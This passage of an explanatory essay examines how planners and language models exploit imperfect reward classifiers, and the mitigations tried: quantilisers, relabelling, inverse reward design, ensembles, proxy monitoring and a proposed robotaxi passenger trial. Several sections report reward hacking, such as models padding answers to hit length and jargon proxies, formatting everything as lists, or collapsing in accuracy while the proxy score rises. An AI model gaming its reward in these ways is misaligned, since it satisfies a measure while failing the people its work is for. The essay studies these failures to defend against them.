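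With *q* = 10 percent, the planner's expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary driving, however wrong its classifier is. If one in 10,000 ordinary trajectories gets a top score it doesn't deserve, a planner with *q* = 1 percent chooses such a trajectory at most 1 percent of the time. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but selecting as hard as possible might leave only the rotten one.

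Best-of-*n* has a similar guarantee if its candidates are random samples of ordinary driving. Each trajectory has *n* chances to be drawn, so the probability of selecting it is at most *n* times its probability in ordinary driving. Best-of-100 therefore has the same harm bound as a quantiliser with *q* = 1 percent. A hand-built set of proposals has no such bound, because it may contain trajectories that ordinary drivers never choose.

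The bound applies to each choice separately, so it doesn't prevent the sway from continuing through a whole ride. Suppose one ordinary eight-second trajectory in 100 contains a slight weave, and these trajectories get the highest scores. A planner with *q* = 1 percent then weaves every time. No single choice does more than 100 times the ordinary harm, but the planner is certain to weave continuously for half an hour, which ordinary drivers practically never do. The bound would cover motion sickness only if the planner chose among whole rides.

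*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilisation offers the best guarantee. Suppose that on ordinary driving the score exceeds actual comfort by at most *k* on average. If the classifier never underrates a trajectory, the quantiliser's average comfort is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. With *k* = 0.01 and *q* = 10 percent, the score is at most 0.1 too high on average. But if the classifier can underrate trajectories by up to *c*, overrating and underrating may cancel on ordinary driving, so serious overrating can go unnoticed. The guaranteed comfort then falls by a further (1 − *q*)*c*/*q*. For *c* = 0.05 this is 0.45, which makes the guarantee nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 1. If there is no limit on underrating, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

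Carey also ran three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A car that had to reach a finish line got points for being further right, a one-legged robot that had to hop forward got points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary optimisation exploited the score in all three tasks, and quantilisers did better each time. However, a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only with *q* = 1 percent. On the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory was a poor guide to these results.

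A smaller *q* leaves fewer examples. One percent of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations is about 38. How to choose *q* is also unresolved, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open problem how a quantilising agent might adjust its threshold as it learns.

### Human faults and forgone gains

Penalties and quantilisers keep the planner near ordinary driving, which has its own faults. If 5 percent of human approaches to a junction tailgate the car in front, and the classifier scores tailgating highly, a quantiliser with *q* = 10 percent may tailgate half the time. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. For comfort, engineers can partly answer this by choosing which human driving to stay close to. They can leave out trips that passengers complained about and favour the defensive style that Basu and colleagues' participants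 preferred, but this won't remove a fault that all the remaining drivers share.

The other objection is that a limited planner misses improvements. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects limiting the amount of optimisation to carry "a significant performance cost" and doubts that it will be worthwhile. The experiments above suggest that this loss varies widely. The χ² penalty lost about a sixth of the available improvement in traffic and nearly nine tenths in pandemic control.

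Limiting optimisation probably sacrifices relatively little passenger comfort, because most rides with a competent driver are already comfortable. The document is about general AI systems, which people build largely to exceed ordinary performance. Still, a car whose sensors detect a queue before a human could see it might brake earlier and more gently than any driver in the recordings, and a strict penalty would discourage this.

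A company could recover some of these gains in stages. It would optimise a little, have passengers try the result and, if they liked it, start the next round from the new planner. But the limits multiply across rounds, so ten rounds with *q* = 50 percent can make a trajectory 1,024 times as common as in human driving. The company would therefore be relying on its passengers to notice the mistakes in each round.

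## Correcting the classifier and checking it with passengers

Limiting the search leaves the classifier's mistakes in place. Engineers can also correct those mistakes or make the planner cautious where they are likely. Most of these methods bring the classifier's score closer to the rating a passenger would give, but do much less to bring that rating closer to the passenger's actual comfort.

### Rating what the planner produces

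The most direct correction is relabelling. Engineers run the planner, have passengers rate the rides it produces, add the ratings to the training data, retrain the classifier and run the planner again. The training data then includes ratings of the trajectories that the planner's search finds.

On the patched road, the result of one round of relabelling depends on how long passengers ride before rating. Suppose the company repeats its original procedure and collects ratings of 1,200 separate 30-second clips of the sway. Passengers call 95 percent of them comfortable, and retraining makes the classifier more confident in its mistake. The ratings are accurate for 30 seconds, so relabelling narrows the gap between score and rating but leaves the gap between rating and comfort over a longer ride unchanged.

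Suppose 20 more passengers ride for the full half hour, and 12 call the ride uncomfortable. The classifier has no input for duration, so it can't distinguish these rides from the clips, and 94 percent of its 1,220 labels for the sway are still "comfortable". Engineers have to add an input, such as the motion sickness dose since the ride began, before the new ratings can have much effect.

With that input, the retrained classifier penalises the sway. The planner might then hold the car half a metre to the left of the lane's centre, which avoids half the patches without weaving but brings the passengers half a metre closer to oncoming lorries. The classifier has no input for that distance either, so the company would need another round of ratings and another input.

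Whether this process ends depends on how widely each correction generalises. An earlier example had 1,000 misjudged trajectories in a million. If each round corrected only the trajectory that passengers rode, the company would need 1,000 rounds, but it would need only ten if each round also corrected 99 similar ones. Both figures assume that retraining creates no new mistakes, but it can, because new ratings also change the scores of trajectories nobody has ridden. Nguyen and colleagues' digit network could still be fooled after many rounds of retraining. Relabelling is more likely to work if the planner stays near ordinary driving, because the planner then has fewer of the classifier's mistakes to find.

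### Treating the written objective as evidence

Relabelling finds a mistake only after passengers have experienced it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) try to anticipate mistakes by treating the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers check a reward function against the situations they have in mind, so it is weak evidence of what they want in other situations.

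Let *w̃* be the weights in the written reward and *w* the weights in the true one. The method assumes that

P(*w̃* given *w*) ∝ e^(β × *V*)

where *V* is the true value, according to *w*, of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in the training situations. The parameter β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible *w*. If no training situation contained lava, every possible weight on lava explains the written reward equally well.

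The researchers tested this on a grid where a robot had to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps also contained 5 percent lava, which the written reward did not mention. A robot that took the reward literally would drive through the lava. A second robot sampled many possible true rewards and chose the path whose lowest score across those rewards was highest, which led it around the lava.

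The planner must plan for the worst case here. Suppose a steady ride has a comfort of 0.7, and a long sway has a comfort of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.4, depending on how much harm long sways do. Ratings of 30-second clips fit all three values equally well. A planner that averages the three values gives the sway 0.73 and chooses it, but one that uses the lowest value gives it 0.4 and chooses the steady ride.

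A harder version of the experiment is closer to the case of a comfort classifier. The robot had no lava detector and received a list of 50 numbers for each square. When the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers, inverse reward design still kept the robot away from lava. When the designer trained a terrain classifier and attached rewards to its output, every method did much worse. The classifier's only labels were dirt, grass and target, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square a target. A comfort classifier likewise has to give an unfamiliar trajectory one of its two labels.

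In principle this method can deal with both gaps, because the candidate rewards concern comfort itself rather than passengers' ratings. But at least one candidate has to be roughly right, and if nobody includes the duration of a sway in any form, none will penalise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as readily as unfamiliar bad ones, and that solving a planning problem during inference is a bottleneck in complex environments. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. For a car, engineers could use disagreements among the candidate rewards to choose which rides passengers rate next.

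### Using several classifiers

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Where the models disagree, at least one is wrong, so a planner can treat disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty λ times the variance. In this invented example, five comfort classifiers give log-odds scores to three trajectories, and λ is 0.5.

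| Trajectory | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Early braking | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Slow sway | 2.5 from all five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the choice is between late and early braking, the mean gives late braking a higher score because four of the five classifiers rate it higher. The minimum and the penalty give early braking a higher score. If the sway is available, it scores highest under all three rules because all five classifiers make the same mistake.

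Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects the rules:

combined score = −β log(average of e^(−*r*/β))

Here *r* is an individual model's score. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. With β = 1, late braking scores −0.42. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a bell curve, but otherwise it can be far too severe. With λ = 2, late braking would score −6, although no classifier gave it less than −2. A variance estimated from five models also has a typical error of about 71 percent, and reducing that to 10 percent would take about 200 models.

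Coste and colleagues tested the rules against a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had. They flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-*n* sampling up to 12,500 answers, taking the minimum or penalising variance led to no overoptimisation, but averaging still did with noisy labels. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones.

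Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got a less encouraging result in *Helping or Herding?*, where they trained reward models on human judgements instead of a gold model's. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models with different seeds. The 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy on ordinary data, but two from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

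Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more errors than models from different runs. In a summarisation test, an evaluator preferred the output chosen by a single reward model to the original model's output 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent for an ensemble from one pretraining run, the kind Coste and colleagues used, and to 90 percent for an ensemble from five runs.

Even the more varied ensembles didn't prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that every member encouraged. For example, a chatbot trained against an ensemble wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summarisers trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied more of the original text, while those trained for factual accuracy came to write short summaries and leave out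 numbers. The researchers suggest that optimisation moves the outputs so far from the training data that all the reward models in the ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding more models doesn't solve this. If each of *J* models has error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the ensemble's average error is

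σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ² and 100 models reduce it to 0.505σ². Adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5σ², the variance that two independent models would give.

Engineers also cannot detect a shared error by studying the scores. If a ride were less comfortable by some amount and every classifier's error were larger by the same amount, the scores would not change. Engineers need an outside measurement, but Afrin and Shihab show that noise in that measurement cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the models. They recommend two outside measurements with independent errors, preferably from different kinds of source. For comfort, these could be passengers' ratings of whole rides and a motion sickness dose calculated from the car's movement.

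In a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, choosing new training examples by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. If a company sent passengers only on rides its classifiers disagreed about, no passenger would test the swaying rides, because the classifiers agree about those.

Other recent work tries to reduce the compute that ensembles need or make them more informative. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output heads did about as well as three separate models. This would help a planner that scores many trajectories a second, but the heads share nearly all of their network, so they may also share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that more complex designs with specialised sub-models generally make scoring slower.

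*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds uncertainty from ensembles or prompts into the training objective. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement among models with disagreement among the people who supplied the labels, and reports up to 93.6 percent fewer reward-hacking incidents on decision-making and control benchmarks. Distinguishing the two kinds of disagreement would be useful for comfort, because more ratings can resolve disagreement between classifiers but not between passengers with different tastes. Neither kind would help detect an uncomfortable ride that all the classifiers and raters rate as comfortable.

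### Tracking the score against a better measure

Engineers can also monitor training by comparing the proxy with a measure of the target that is harder to collect. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did this in *Better Call Reward* with a language model that answered yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. They also recorded a true reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, but did not train the model on it.

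They calculated the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window, along with a quantity they call the regret gap:

regret gap = rise in proxy − α × rise in true reward

The factor α, which comes from the first tenth of training, puts the two rewards on the same scale. The proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.02, while the regret gap ended at about 1.1. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent.

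The model had learned to write until it reached its length limit, and the instructions told it to put the answer last. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether it had learned to avoid answering or ran out of room. The experiment used one model and one random seed.

The monitoring worked less well than the final figures suggest. Before training, the model was right on 50 percent of the test questions and wrong on 40 percent, so its average true reward was 0.10. After training, accuracy had collapsed, but the average true reward had fallen only to about 0.03, because a missing answer scored better than a wrong one. The formula for α also assumes that proxy and true reward move together early in training, but on a smaller test set, accuracy had already fallen from 50.0 to 33.3 percent within the first tenth of training.

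A robotaxi company would need passengers to keep rating the current planner's rides throughout training. It would need about 140 rated rides before the change and another 140 after it to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.3 with reasonable confidence.

The correlation between score and comfort can also fall when the classifier hasn't changed. In the earlier bell-curve example, the correlation is 0.71 across all trajectories. It is only about 0.33 among trajectories that each scored highest in a search of 1,000 candidates, because their scores are all high and differ little. These rides are still more comfortable than average, so engineers should track the average passenger rating as well as its correlation with the score.

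### Keeping a check out of training

One of Sahoo and Shenk's diagnostics failed because it overlapped with the proxy. It was meant to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but it used the same three features as the proxy and depended mostly on length. Training raised its score from 0.84 to 0.98, so close to the maximum of 1 that it could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem with an evaluator trained on the same data as their reward models. A separate language model not trained on those data detected more reward hacking.

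Leaving a good check out of training means giving up the improvement that training on it could bring. Suppose 20 percent of a company's candidate planners are truly comfortable, and a check passes 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the others. About 43 percent of the planners that pass are comfortable. If the company trains on the check until every planner passes, the check can no longer distinguish comfortable planners from the others. Passengers are still better off than with the 43 percent if training has raised the share of comfortable planners to 50 percent, but worse off if it has raised the share only to 30 percent. The company needs another measure to find out which has happened.

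It makes sense, then, to train on checks that are easy to run and replace, such as a motion sickness dose, and to keep passengers' ratings of whole rides for the final test. The passengers in that test should not be the ones whose ratings are used to retrain the classifier.

A company can also make a passenger test unreliable by using it to choose between planners, even if it never trains on the ratings. Suppose it builds 20 equally comfortable planners and tests each with 30 passengers, whose ratings have a standard deviation of one point. Each planner's average rating has a standard error of 0.18 points, so the best of the 20 will appear, on average, about 0.34 points better than it is. If the company keeps adjusting its planners and releasing whichever does best on the same test, the test becomes another proxy. Testing the winner once more with new passengers removes this bias, provided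 the company doesn't use the new ratings to choose again.

### A proposed passenger trial

The following trial is a proposal. It would compare a new planner with the one it is meant to replace.

Each passenger would take two rides on the same route at the same time of day, one with each planner. The rides would be at least a day apart so that nausea from one doesn't affect the other, and a random half of the passengers would start with the new planner. Neither the passengers nor the staff in the car would know which planner was in use. To check this blinding, passengers would guess at the end which ride used the new planner, and the blinding would have failed if far more than half guessed correctly.

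Rides would last at least 40 minutes and include stop-and-go traffic, bends and a worn road. The company would recruit people of different ages rather than rely on its own engineers, including some who easily get carsick and some who seldom ride in cars. Some would sit in the back and read, as many riders do.

During the ride, passengers would press a button whenever they felt uncomfortable, which would help engineers find the cause. Afterward, they would rate comfort, nausea and how safe they felt in separate questions, then answer the nausea question again that evening. Anyone could end a ride early. The analysis would count an early ending as a bad result, because otherwise the people who felt worst would drop out of the comparison.

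After the second ride, each passenger would say which of the two was more comfortable. The company would choose this question as the main result before the trial, so that it couldn't later pick whichever question favoured the new planner. If 70 percent of people prefer one planner, a trial with about 47 passengers has an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If only 60 percent do, the trial needs about 194 passengers for the same chance.

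Severe sickness is too rare for a small trial to measure directly. If the old planner made 2 percent of passengers vomit and the new one 8 percent, and 50 passengers rode with each, there would be about one case with the old planner and four with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The graded nausea ratings would be more informative. The company could limit how much they may worsen, even if most passengers prefer the new planner, because a planner that feels slightly smoother to most people might be unbearable for a few.

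Once the company had made its decision, it could add the ratings to the classifier's training data. It would then need new passengers for the next trial.
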